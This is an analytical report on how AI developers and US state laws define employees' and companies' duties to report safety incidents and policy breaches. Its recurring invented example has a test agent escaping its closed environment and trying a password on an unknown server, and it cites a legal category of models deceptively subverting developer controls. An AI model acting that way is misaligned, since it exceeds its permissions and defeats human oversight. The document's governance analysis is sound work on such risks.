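# Reporting Duties for Employees of AI Developers: Personal Judgement or an Explicit Standard

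## What does it mean for an employee to have a duty to report?

A duty to report is an obligation, in law or in company policy, to tell a named recipient about something one has seen. Lawyers in Illinois must report another lawyer's fraud when they learn of it, and banks must report customer transactions that look like money laundering. At companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the employees who train and test them are often the first to see a dangerous behaviour or a security lapse. They may also be the first to notice a breach of the company's safety framework, its published rules for managing severe risks.

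A duty to report has a trigger, the condition under which an employee must report what they have observed. A judgement trigger requires employees to report when they believe or suspect that something is wrong. An explicit standard is a trigger that the employer or a regulator wrote in advance, such as a list of events or a stated threshold.

An invented case illustrates the difference. An engineer at an AI developer is testing an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The test runs in a closed environment where every website and server should be fake. Reading the log the next morning, she finds that the agent connected to a server she doesn't recognise and tried a password, which failed. She can't tell from the log whether the server is part of the simulation or belongs to a real company, and nobody has complained.

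### Duty, permission and protection

Whether the engineer must report is a separate question from whether she may, and from whether she is protected if she does. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, cites Costa Rica, where the law gives citizens a right to report alleged corruption and public officials a duty to do so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines protection as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing.

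Much of what people loosely call "whistleblower law" permits and protects reporting but does not require it. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), workers "may" report breaches of EU law, and they qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. A worker who keeps quiet about a breach has not broken the directive. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires the company to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to a summary by METR, an organisation that evaluates such models. METR's summary says the law protects employees who report with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It also protects those whose job is to assess or manage risk when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. So the invented engineer's company could have a legal duty to report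 while she has only protection, unless its own policy gives her a duty.

All three can exist together. In *Answering the Top 10 Questions About a Lawyer's Duty to Report Misconduct*, Andreoni (2021) explains that Illinois lawyers must report certain serious misconduct by other lawyers, may report lesser matters, and have broad immunity from civil suits when they report. A duty without protection is a worse combination. U4 cites criticism from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime of countries that require officials to report corruption but leave them exposed to reprisals. Slovakia's criminal code partly addresses this problem by excusing people who could not report without putting themselves or someone close to them in serious danger.

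A duty to report can also exist without a penalty for breaking it. China's criminal procedure law gives everyone a "right and duty" to report crimes, but sets no penalty for failing to do so. U4 found little evidence that a legal duty by itself increases the detection of corruption, and no figures on how many people had faced punishment for failing to report. That evidence concerns corruption in public life, not AI companies, but it is a reason not to assume that writing "must" into a policy changes much.

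### Incidents and violations

The scope of the duty matters as much as its force. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have (a near miss), whether or not anyone broke a rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a definition of this kind. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines "AI incident" more narrowly, as an event that caused actual harm, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard".

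A violation is a breach of law or company policy, whether or not harm followed. Medicine sometimes uses the word more narrowly. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009) drew up definitions for the World Health Organization in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*. They define a violation as a deliberate departure from a procedure, standard or rule, and an error as an unintended failure. They note that both increase risk even when no incident occurs.

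If the engineer set up the network filter exactly as the manual prescribes and the agent still found a way through to a real server, there was an incident but no violation. If she left the filter off to save time and the agent touched nothing real, she committed a violation, but there was probably no incident. A duty to report only violations would miss the agent's escape in the first case. This is a problem for AI developers because a new model can do dangerous things that nobody thought to write a rule about. A duty to report only actual harm would miss even more. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm.

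### Who receives the report

A duty to report specifies who must receive the report, and telling someone else may not satisfy it. The North Carolina State Bar's *I'm Telling Mom*, a guide for lawyers, warns that neither talking to the Bar's ethics counsel nor a referral to the assistance programme for impaired lawyers satisfies the duty to report a colleague's misconduct. By the same logic, if the engineer's company requires her to report to the security team, a worried message in her own team's chat does not count.

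Inside a company, an employee can report to a manager, a compliance team (the staff who check that the company follows laws and its own policies) or the board of directors. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides routes to all three. Outside the company, an employee can report to regulators and other public authorities, which for AI developers include California's Attorney General and the European AI Office, or to the police, mainly about crimes and threats to life. An employee can also inform the public, usually through the press. The EU directive's terms for these steps are internal reporting, external reporting to the competent authorities, and public disclosure. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through special internal channels, or to authorities or the public outside the company, so an ordinary report to a manager is not whistleblowing, even when the employee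 has a duty to make it.

Rules also differ on who must report when several people see the same thing. In Great Britain, *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require employees to tell their employer about serious dangers at work, but only if nobody has already done so. According to Andreoni, Illinois lawyers must report even misconduct that is already common knowledge. If three engineers read the same log, the British approach spares the company two duplicate reports, but each engineer can assume that another has reported the problem unless the company makes reports visible to the team.

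### Five triggers, from belief to list

Triggers for a duty to report differ in how much the employee has to decide. At one end of the scale, the trigger is the employee's actual belief, so the engineer must report if she thinks the agent reached a real system. If she thinks the server was probably fake, she has no duty to report, even if she reached that conclusion carelessly.

Some rules require more than belief. In North Carolina and Illinois, a lawyer must report another lawyer's misconduct only if they "know" of it. Andreoni says this means more than suspicion but less than certainty, and that the test is what a lawyer could reasonably infer was more likely than not. The lawyer has no duty to investigate further. Under the same wording, an engineer who thought there was a 40% chance that a server was real would not have to report, or even look up the address. That is a serious weakness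 when a few minutes of checking might settle the question.

Reasonable belief moves the test outside the employee's head. It is a belief that a person with similar knowledge could hold in the same circumstances, even if it proves wrong. In protection laws the phrase mostly shelters honest mistakes. In duties it can work the other way and catch people who should have worried but didn't. The British regulations cover any situation that a person with the employee's training "would reasonably consider" a serious and immediate danger, and South African law, by U4's account, reaches certain officials who "ought reasonably to have known or suspected" corruption. Under a trigger like that, the engineer who shrugs at the log is in breach if a competent colleague would have been alarmed. (The British regulations themselves would not help here, since they concern health and safety at work and not a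 stranger's server.)

The next option is a general criterion, a phrase that the employer writes and the staff apply. OpenAI uses one for a related problem, the handling of dangerous users. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If the same phrase applied to the test agent, the engineer would have to decide whether the risk was credible, given that the agent tried one password and failed, and whether it was imminent, given that the run ended last night. She could honestly answer no to both and stay silent, even if she were sure that the server was real.

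A numerical threshold replaces the adjective with a quantity. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways such as an AI-run cyberattack. By that standard, the engineer has nothing to report. Her employer could set a much lower threshold, such as more than one connection to an unrecognised address in a single run, and she would only have to count. A numerical threshold makes the duty clearer only if the employee can observe the quantity it uses, and nobody can count eventual casualties from a log.

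At the far end is the closed list. California's list of incidents that companies must report, in METR's summary, covers:

- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a catastrophic risk that has come about
- unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leading to death or injury
- a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls

The engineer's log shows no injury or stolen weights, so the incident fits nothing on the list unless the agent deceived someone to get out. A developer could give staff its own list, with an entry such as "any connection from a test environment to an address outside the approved range". The engineer would then check the address against the range and report a mismatch, whatever she thought of it.

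Lists of what must be reported fail in borderline cases. Wei and Heim describe a finding that, in American states whose data-breach laws exempted encrypted data from notification, companies did not report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key.

### Writing the standard and applying it

Who writes the standard and who applies it to the facts are separate questions. Treating this scale as a choice between human judgement and written rules confuses the two. Even when an employer writes the whole standard, the employee may still have to make the difficult judgement of whether the facts meet it.

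*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A "rule" has its content before anyone acts, like a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A "standard" gets its content afterwards, as when a law bans "hazardous" releases and a court later decides which substances were hazardous. (Kaplow's "standard" is close to the opposite of an explicit standard in the sense of a trigger fixed in advance.) The difference is one of degree and depends more on what people understand beforehand than on the wording. If everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study, even a vague law works much like a rule. An AI developer could do something similar by leaving only the phrase "credible risk" in its policy but circulating twenty worked examples of what it means, which would give staff most of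 a list.

Applying a written reporting standard can still require judgment. *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier description of OpenAI's criterion for police referrals, says the company may refer a case if human reviewers determine that it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI wrote the test, but a reviewer has to decide whether a given conversation meets it. In legal ethics, many jurisdictions once required lawyers to report every violation of their professional rules, and the requirement proved unenforceable. North Carolina's rule now covers only violations that raise a "substantial question" about a lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness, and according to its official comment, complying takes "a measure of judgment".

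For the test agent, small changes in a rule's wording determine how much judgement the engineer has to use. "Report any contact with a real outside system" requires judgement, even though it looks explicit, because she doesn't know whether the system was real. "Report any connection outside the approved range" requires only a fact she can check. The judgement about whether the server was real then passes to triage, the first sorting of reports by someone other than the reporter. The people doing triage may have better tools for tracing an address, but they will have to look at more reports.

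### Over-reporting and under-reporting

Any trigger can prompt a report that isn't needed or fail to prompt one that is. Researchers who study detection, whether of radar signals or remembered words, sort the outcomes into four categories, which also apply to the engineer's choice.

| | The matter needed the recipient's attention | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| **She reports** | Hit: the security team learns of a real intrusion | False alarm: the team spends an hour tracing a fake server |
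| **She stays silent** | Miss: a real company's server was attacked and nobody acts | Correct silence: nothing lost |

Under-reporting consists of misses, which are serious matters that someone saw and nobody reported. Over-reporting means sending so many false alarms, or reports of matters that did not need the recipient's attention, that they take up the recipient's time or hide serious cases. How a case is classified also depends on who receives the report. A report that an agent connected to a fake server may waste the security team's time but still interest researchers who study whether the agent would attack a real one.

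When serious cases are rare, even careful people generate mostly false alarms. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* uses a memory test with 50 old items and 50 new ones as a teaching example. The subject correctly calls 40 of the old items old, a hit rate of 80%, and wrongly calls 5 of the new ones old, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 45 "old" answers, 40 are right. Suppose the staff of an AI developer have the same two rates, and its agents produce 1,000 unusual connections a year, 10 of them serious (again, invented numbers). Staff would report 8 of the serious ones and 99 of the others. Only about one report in thirteen would matter, although the staff are as good at telling the two apart as the subject of the memory test.

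Past some point, extra reports do harm. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that face fines for failing to report money laundering, and showed how excessive reporting can dilute the value of each report until more reports carry less information. A developer can at least detect this, because every false alarm passes through triage and can be counted. Unreported problems leave no such record, so if the engineer stays silent and the server was real, the company may find out only when the server's owner calls.

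## What do AI developers ask their employees to report?

Whether the engineer with the strange log has a duty to report depends first on who employs her, and outsiders cannot look up the answer at most AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that only two of nine leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a public policy on raising concerns in June 2026. Evidence about the other seven comes from codes of conduct, company statements and survey answers, which rarely include the exact wording of what triggers a duty to report.

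OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on employees to judge when they must report. Neither policy sets a numerical threshold or gives a complete list of reportable events. The main difference is what an employee has to suspect, which is a breach of the company's safety framework at Anthropic and misconduct by a person at OpenAI. OpenAI covers concerns about dangerous models separately, in softer wording.

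### Anthropic: suspected breaches of the safety framework

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. In December 2025 the company published a separate document, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, on how to report breaches of the RSP. Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy has a narrow scope. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, noted that misconduct and breaches of law outside that scope fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Anthropic described one of these, an internal whistleblowing policy that broadly covers breaches of law, company policies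 and company standards.

The RSP document is inconsistent about whether employees must report. Its table of roles makes every employee responsible for reporting "suspected" noncompliance, but other passages state that employees "may" report it. The wording is firmer for managers, who must escalate a possible breach as soon as they hear of it. The 2026 revision also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, but asking does not start an investigation. An employee who only asks informally would not have done her part under the strict logic that the North Carolina State Bar applies to lawyers who consult its ethics counsel, though she could reasonably think she had if she heard nothing more.

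Under a general clause in the document, Anthropic can discipline employees for breaching the policy, but it is unclear whether staying silent counts as a breach. If reporting is a responsibility, an employee who suspected a breach and kept quiet has not met it, and the clause seems to apply. But each "may" in the document counts against that reading, because an employee does not breach a permission by not using it. The clause most clearly applies to a manager who does not pass on a concern, because a manager's duty is unambiguous. It probably also applies to an employee who understood that the company was breaking its framework and helped to hide it. The case for disciplining someone who was merely uneasy looks weak, because Anthropic would have to show that she really suspected noncompliance, and she could answer that she had not.

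The ambiguity harms the employee more than the company. As AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains, American technology companies usually employ people "at will" and can dismiss them at their discretion, whatever their internal policies promise. Anthropic may therefore not need the discipline clause to dismiss an employee who stays silent. Employees also can't assume that a court would enforce the company's promise not to retaliate, unless a statute protects them too.

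### How clear is "noncompliance"?

A duty to report suspected breaches can only be as clear as the rules it covers. Employees can check some commitments in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* just by looking at dates, such as the commitment to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Other commitments depend on the company's motives. For example, Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it is failing to reach them. An employee who sees a goal made less ambitious has to work out why her colleagues changed it before she can suspect a breach.

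Anthropic promises an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version counts as significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The decision belongs to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the framework), the Board, or the trust that helps to choose the Board. Anthropic points out that many employees will see the unredacted report and can raise concerns if they disagree. The company is relying on these employees as a check, but the framework does not require them to raise concerns.

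Anthropic's record shows how varied the resulting reports could be. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the framework and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In another case, the framework was ambiguous about whether replacing a set of placeholder tests also required a change to the policy. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

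Under a duty to report suspected noncompliance with the framework, staff would have to report both a three-day delay and a weak testing method. Anyone with the schedule could spot the delay, which barely needs an executive's attention. The weak testing method is more serious because it can hide a dangerous ability, but only a specialist is likely to recognise it as a breach. Staff could therefore easily report trivial breaches under this duty but would struggle to notice some serious ones.

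It can also miss breaches of other rules. Anthropic wrote a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. That framework covers cyberattacks by or with the help of Anthropic's models, a risk for which the RSP sets no threshold, so a breach of the framework may not breach the RSP. The company's broader internal policy presumably covers such cases, but an employee would have to know which document applies.

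According to AIWI, reports at Anthropic originally went through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. The officer also interprets the framework, so the same person decided what the rules meant and was the first to receive reports that the company had broken them. Under the July 2026 framework, staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include an executive who does not report to the officer. A report about the officer must reach at least one member of the Board.

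Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, document each report and its findings, and update the Board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it does, the Board can see how many false alarms the policy produces. Few outsiders have this information about any AI company.

### OpenAI: misconduct and safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 2026 is much broader. It applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and divides what they might report into "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns".

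For misconduct the trigger is very low. OpenAI expects staff to report conduct that "might violate" its policies, and anyone unsure whether something counts should "tell us anyway". A possibility is enough. The company has in effect chosen to accept false alarms, on the ground that early reports stop small problems from growing. Its promise of protection roughly matches. A person reports in good faith if she reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred, and she loses protection for a report that she knows to be false or misleading. (An honest but unreasonable suspicion falls somewhere between the two.)

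OpenAI's policy is less clear about how strong the duty to report is than about what triggers it. In different places, OpenAI writes that staff "should" speak up, that it "asks" them to, and that it "expects" them to, but it never uses "must" in these passages. It threatens dismissal for retaliation, but the policy includes no penalty for silence. OpenAI also expects managers to escalate issues promptly through the right channels, which is close to Anthropic's rule for managers.

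OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. This covers a biased answer as well as a dangerous new ability. But OpenAI asks staff to escalate such a concern only if discussion and collaboration are not addressing it, so employees have to judge both whether there is a risk and whether discussion is working.

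OpenAI's reason is that these questions need a lot of context, which normal research, product and launch meetings provide. This is fair, since experts can disagree about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous, and a compliance officer cannot settle the matter alone. The drawback is that discussions can drag on, especially in a team with a launch date, and an employee who dislikes conflict can tell herself that her colleagues are still addressing the problem. OpenAI does allow anyone to go to its Compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line "at any time".

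### What the word "intentional" does

Breaches of OpenAI's own safety rules can count as either misconduct or AI safety concerns. The list of misconduct includes violations of law related to the safe development, testing or use of AI, and "intentional" violations of company policies on the same subjects. The examples of AI safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

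Suppose a team launches without a test that the framework requires before launch. If the team skipped the test on purpose, that is misconduct, and OpenAI expects a colleague who finds out to report it. If the team forgot, she appears to have only a safety concern, which OpenAI only encourages her to raise, even though the consequences for the public could be identical.

It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI treats an accidental breach of an AI safety policy as misconduct. Such a breach would fit OpenAI's general definition of misconduct, which begins with any conduct that violates company policy. But OpenAI added "intentional" to the entry on AI safety and not to the one on security, probably on purpose. Careless mishandling of restricted data therefore counts as misconduct, while a careless breach of an AI safety policy seemingly does not. A sensible motive for such a rule is that researchers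 who fear a disciplinary case over every honest mistake may hide their mistakes.

Intention is a poor trigger for a report, though, because the person who has to report usually can't observe it. The hypothetical engineer might find that a colleague's test ran with the network filter off, but be unable to tell from the log whether he forgot or was saving time. The instruction to report when unsure partly solves this problem, as long as she knows that intention matters. A breach of law also counts as misconduct whether or not anyone intended it, so an unintentional failure to follow the framework would still belong in the stricter category if it also violated SB 53.

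### What happens after each kind of report

The category determines what OpenAI does next. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then assigns an investigator without a conflict of interest, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. The process can end in discipline.

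At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. Compliance may conclude that they are and end the review, or it may take the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safety decisions) or to the Board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It will tell the reporter when the review ends, but the deadlines of two and 30 days appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

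If someone accidentally breached OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a review could therefore examine who made the decision without determining whether a breach occurred. Anthropic's policy is narrower but stronger on this point, because the company promises to investigate every report of possible noncompliance with its own framework, intentional or not.

### What OpenAI changed after 2024

The older version, from October 2024, was three pages long and blunter. OpenAI told staff that they had "a responsibility to speak up" if they suspected or observed misconduct or any other violation of law or company policy, and to speak up "when in doubt". The examples included violations of company policies on AI safety and were not limited to intentional ones. Managers had a particular responsibility to actively spot problems as well as raise them.

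That version also asked staff not to investigate themselves, to avoid compromising the company's inquiry. The 2026 policy drops this request, so employees are freer to look up a server's address and rule out some false alarms on their own.

The 2024 text was weaker on dangers that involved no breach. Complaints about product launches, research plans and other business decisions went to the teams responsible for those decisions. An employee who thought a launch was unsafe would probably have had to argue with the people who had planned it. AIWI reviewed that version and found it unclear what would trigger an independent investigation. The new category of AI safety concerns lets such an employee report through Compliance, and the report can reach the Board.

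In a preliminary assessment, AIWI welcomed the policy as the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It counted the separate safety category and the new deadlines among the main improvements. The assessment does not discuss the word "intentional" or the placement of the deadlines in the section on misconduct.

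It did note that OpenAI still describes no appeal for an employee who disagrees with an outcome and gives little detail on how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is uncertain how much the outside review changed.

Overall, the 2026 policy covers more kinds of danger than the 2024 one and handles them better, but it sets lower expectations for staff who see an accidental breach of a safety rule.

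### The engineer's log under both policies

At Anthropic, the engineer who finds that a test agent tried a password on an unknown server has probably not seen noncompliance with the RSP, unless someone skipped a safeguard it requires. Anthropic says employees "can" also use a general forum for safety concerns or an emergency alert system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services.

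At OpenAI, her log is evidence of unsafe model behaviour, which the company lists as an example of a safety concern. OpenAI encourages her to raise it, preferably in discussion with her team. The wording is firmer for anything that might break the law, which staff "should speak up" about. That applies here if it occurs to her that trying a password on a stranger's server might be illegal.

Neither policy clearly obliges her to report an incident in which no person did anything wrong. Both companies may have security procedures that do, and that come much closer to listing what must be reported. But the published policies of these two companies, the most open developers in the industry, mainly require employees to report people who break rules.

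### Companies that publish less

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct sets out channels through which employees can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In the institute's late 2025 survey, however, Google answered that its policy was public, linked to the code, and added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing.

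The same survey asked which matters each policy covers. Google and Anthropic ticked all five options:

- violations of law
- violations of the company's safety framework
- credible safety concerns that break no specific rule
- pressure to compromise on safety
- misleading statements to outsiders about what the company's AI can do

OpenAI ticked every option except the last, and xAI ticked only violations of law. These answers describe what staff may report with protection, and the survey had no question about what they must report.

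Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available to its staff but not to the public. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further protocol for AI. The protocol would cover noncompliance with Meta's safety framework (the Advanced AI Scaling Framework) and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees "will be able to" report, anonymously if they wish, and every report would eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

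The phrase about danger closely follows the wording SB 53 uses to define which reports it protects. It sets a very high threshold for what staff should report to the company, and a failed password attempt would fall far below it. In practice, the reference to the safety framework will probably determine most of what staff report.

xAI has published no policy. It has stated that employees have protections for raising concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which is a promise about protection and creates no duty. Mistral, the French developer, says that it has a formal whistleblower policy, but it describes an anonymous channel for users and has not made the policy public.

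Among the Chinese developers in the index, the institute found no public whistleblower policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped that part of the survey. Alibaba has no public policy either, but under the group's code of ethics, employees "should" report relevant information about violations of law, the code or related company policies to the Compliance Officer. "Should" is a stronger verb than Google, Meta or xAI use in anything the institute cites. However, the code is a general corporate document, and the institute's summary doesn't tie it to dangerous model behaviour.

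Some of this secrecy is deliberate. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### What the outside assessments measure

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. In July 2026 the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta. xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

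The Future of Life Institute gives zero points where it has no information, so a low score can mean a bad policy or an undisclosed one. It also accepts companies' survey answers as evidence, which helps explain how Google, which has no public policy, can outscore OpenAI. Meta scored 2.2 in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), when it did not answer the survey. It answered in the next round, and its score more than doubled. Some of that rise may reflect disclosure rather than any change in what Meta's employees experience. The institute added that Meta's reasonable score is hard to reconcile with its active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

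A larger limitation for comparing judgement with an explicit standard is that none of the 29 scored items covers whether an employee has a duty to report, what triggers that duty or what happens to someone who stays silent. The items cover reporting channels, protection, investigations, governance and AI-specific safeguards. One item gives points for a broad and clear scope, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got 8 out of 10 for it in 2025. Replacing "may" with "must" throughout a policy would not change a company's score, and Alibaba got no points for its use of "should".

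A reporting duty also has no effect on employees who don't know about it. *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's publication campaign, reports that in interviews with current and former insiders at leading AI developers, a large share did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

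This is rare evidence from inside AI companies, but AIWI doesn't say how many people responded, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may trust their employers less than other employees do. The institute's 2025 scores are consistent with this evidence. All eight companies scored zero for staff training, though a zero may only mean that nobody disclosed anything.

According to AIWI, none of the major AI developers publishes figures on how often employees use its whistleblowing policy, which would help show how well these policies work. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft (which is not among the companies it grades), Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Without figures from AI developers, outsiders can compare the wording of the reporting duties but not the number of reports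 each one produces.

### The duties side by side

The table shows the position as of mid-2026. "Not public" means that the company has not disclosed the wording.

| Company | Matter | Trigger | Strength of duty | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Suspected noncompliance | A "responsibility" in one passage, "may" in others; managers must escalate at once | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a Board member if the report concerns the officer |
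| OpenAI | Misconduct, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Conduct that might violate law or policy | Expected, with no stated penalty for silence | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line |
| OpenAI | AI safety concerns, including noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework | Good-faith concern that discussion is not addressing | Asked and encouraged | Normal business channels, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
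| Google | All five matters in the 2025 survey | Not public | Employees "can" raise concerns | Channels in the code of conduct |
| Meta (protocol in development) | Breach of its safety framework; danger from a catastrophic risk | Noncompliance, or a "specific and substantial" danger | Employees "will be able to" report | Internal governance function, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk |
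| xAI | Violations of law | Not public | Protection; no known duty | Government agencies, for imminent threats; internal rules not public |
| Alibaba | Violations of law, the code of ethics or group policies | Not public for AI risks | Employees "should" report | Compliance Officer |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

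## When must the company itself report, and whose knowledge counts?

New laws on the most capable AI models govern what the company, or "frontier developer", must report to a government. They put no reporting duty on the engineer, and the company's internal policy governs what she must tell her employer. But the company can report only what its staff or monitoring software detect and pass on, so an engineer who keeps a strange log to herself can make her employer miss a deadline that no manager knew about.

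### California's list and deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If a company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

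Three of the four categories on California's list require actual harm. A thief could therefore copy an entire frontier model without creating a critical safety incident, as long as nobody was killed or injured. (The part of SB 53 that protects staff who report has a slightly wider definition, which includes damage to property.)

Only deception by a model can qualify without any harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California's list is an explicit standard in form, but this entry requires expert judgement about whether a model was deceiving anyone and how much the risk rose.

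The company's report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later, which makes it easier to report before it has all the facts.

A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

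### When a company's own rule becomes law

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking the framework carries the same penalty as failing to report an incident. The state can therefore enforce a standard that the company wrote for itself.

This matters for employees because the framework must describe how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Suppose the engineer's employer writes in its framework that staff will report within a day any connection outside the approved range. If she ignores the rule, the company has arguably broken its framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though the connection is not on California's list.

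The company therefore has a reason to keep precise rules out of the framework. SB 53 does not prescribe how detailed the description must be, so the company can publish a general statement and put the exact trigger in an unpublished staff manual. Breaking the manual's rules would not by itself lead to the penalty. The company can also loosen a published rule, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it can't describe a reporting system it doesn't run, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

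New York and Illinois have passed similar but slightly stricter laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, including incidents. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has penalties on the same scale and, from 2028, requires a yearly outside audit of whether the company followed its framework. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, and would presumably check how a worried engineer's report reaches the people who decide.

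### What starts the clock

The final wording of New York's RAISE Act closed a loophole in the deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced an agreement to amend it. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a deadline of 72 hours after the company had "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. Under that wording, a company whose committee took three weeks to decide would have had three weeks and three days to report, and a company that never decided would have had no deadline.

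The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), still counts the 72 hours from the determination that an incident has occurred, but adds an alternative starting point, the company "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief wording. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law.

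Federal rules still rely on the company's own determination when it is publicly listed, and according to CNA, such a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is a bill with a much wider scope than any of the state laws. Representative Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, and according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred.

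The federal bill's "reasonably believes" test sounds like the New York test but is probably weaker, because a company must actually believe something to reasonably believe it. If a company had all the facts but carelessly concluded that nothing was wrong, its reporting deadline would start running in New York, but might not under the federal bill.

Another proposal in Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

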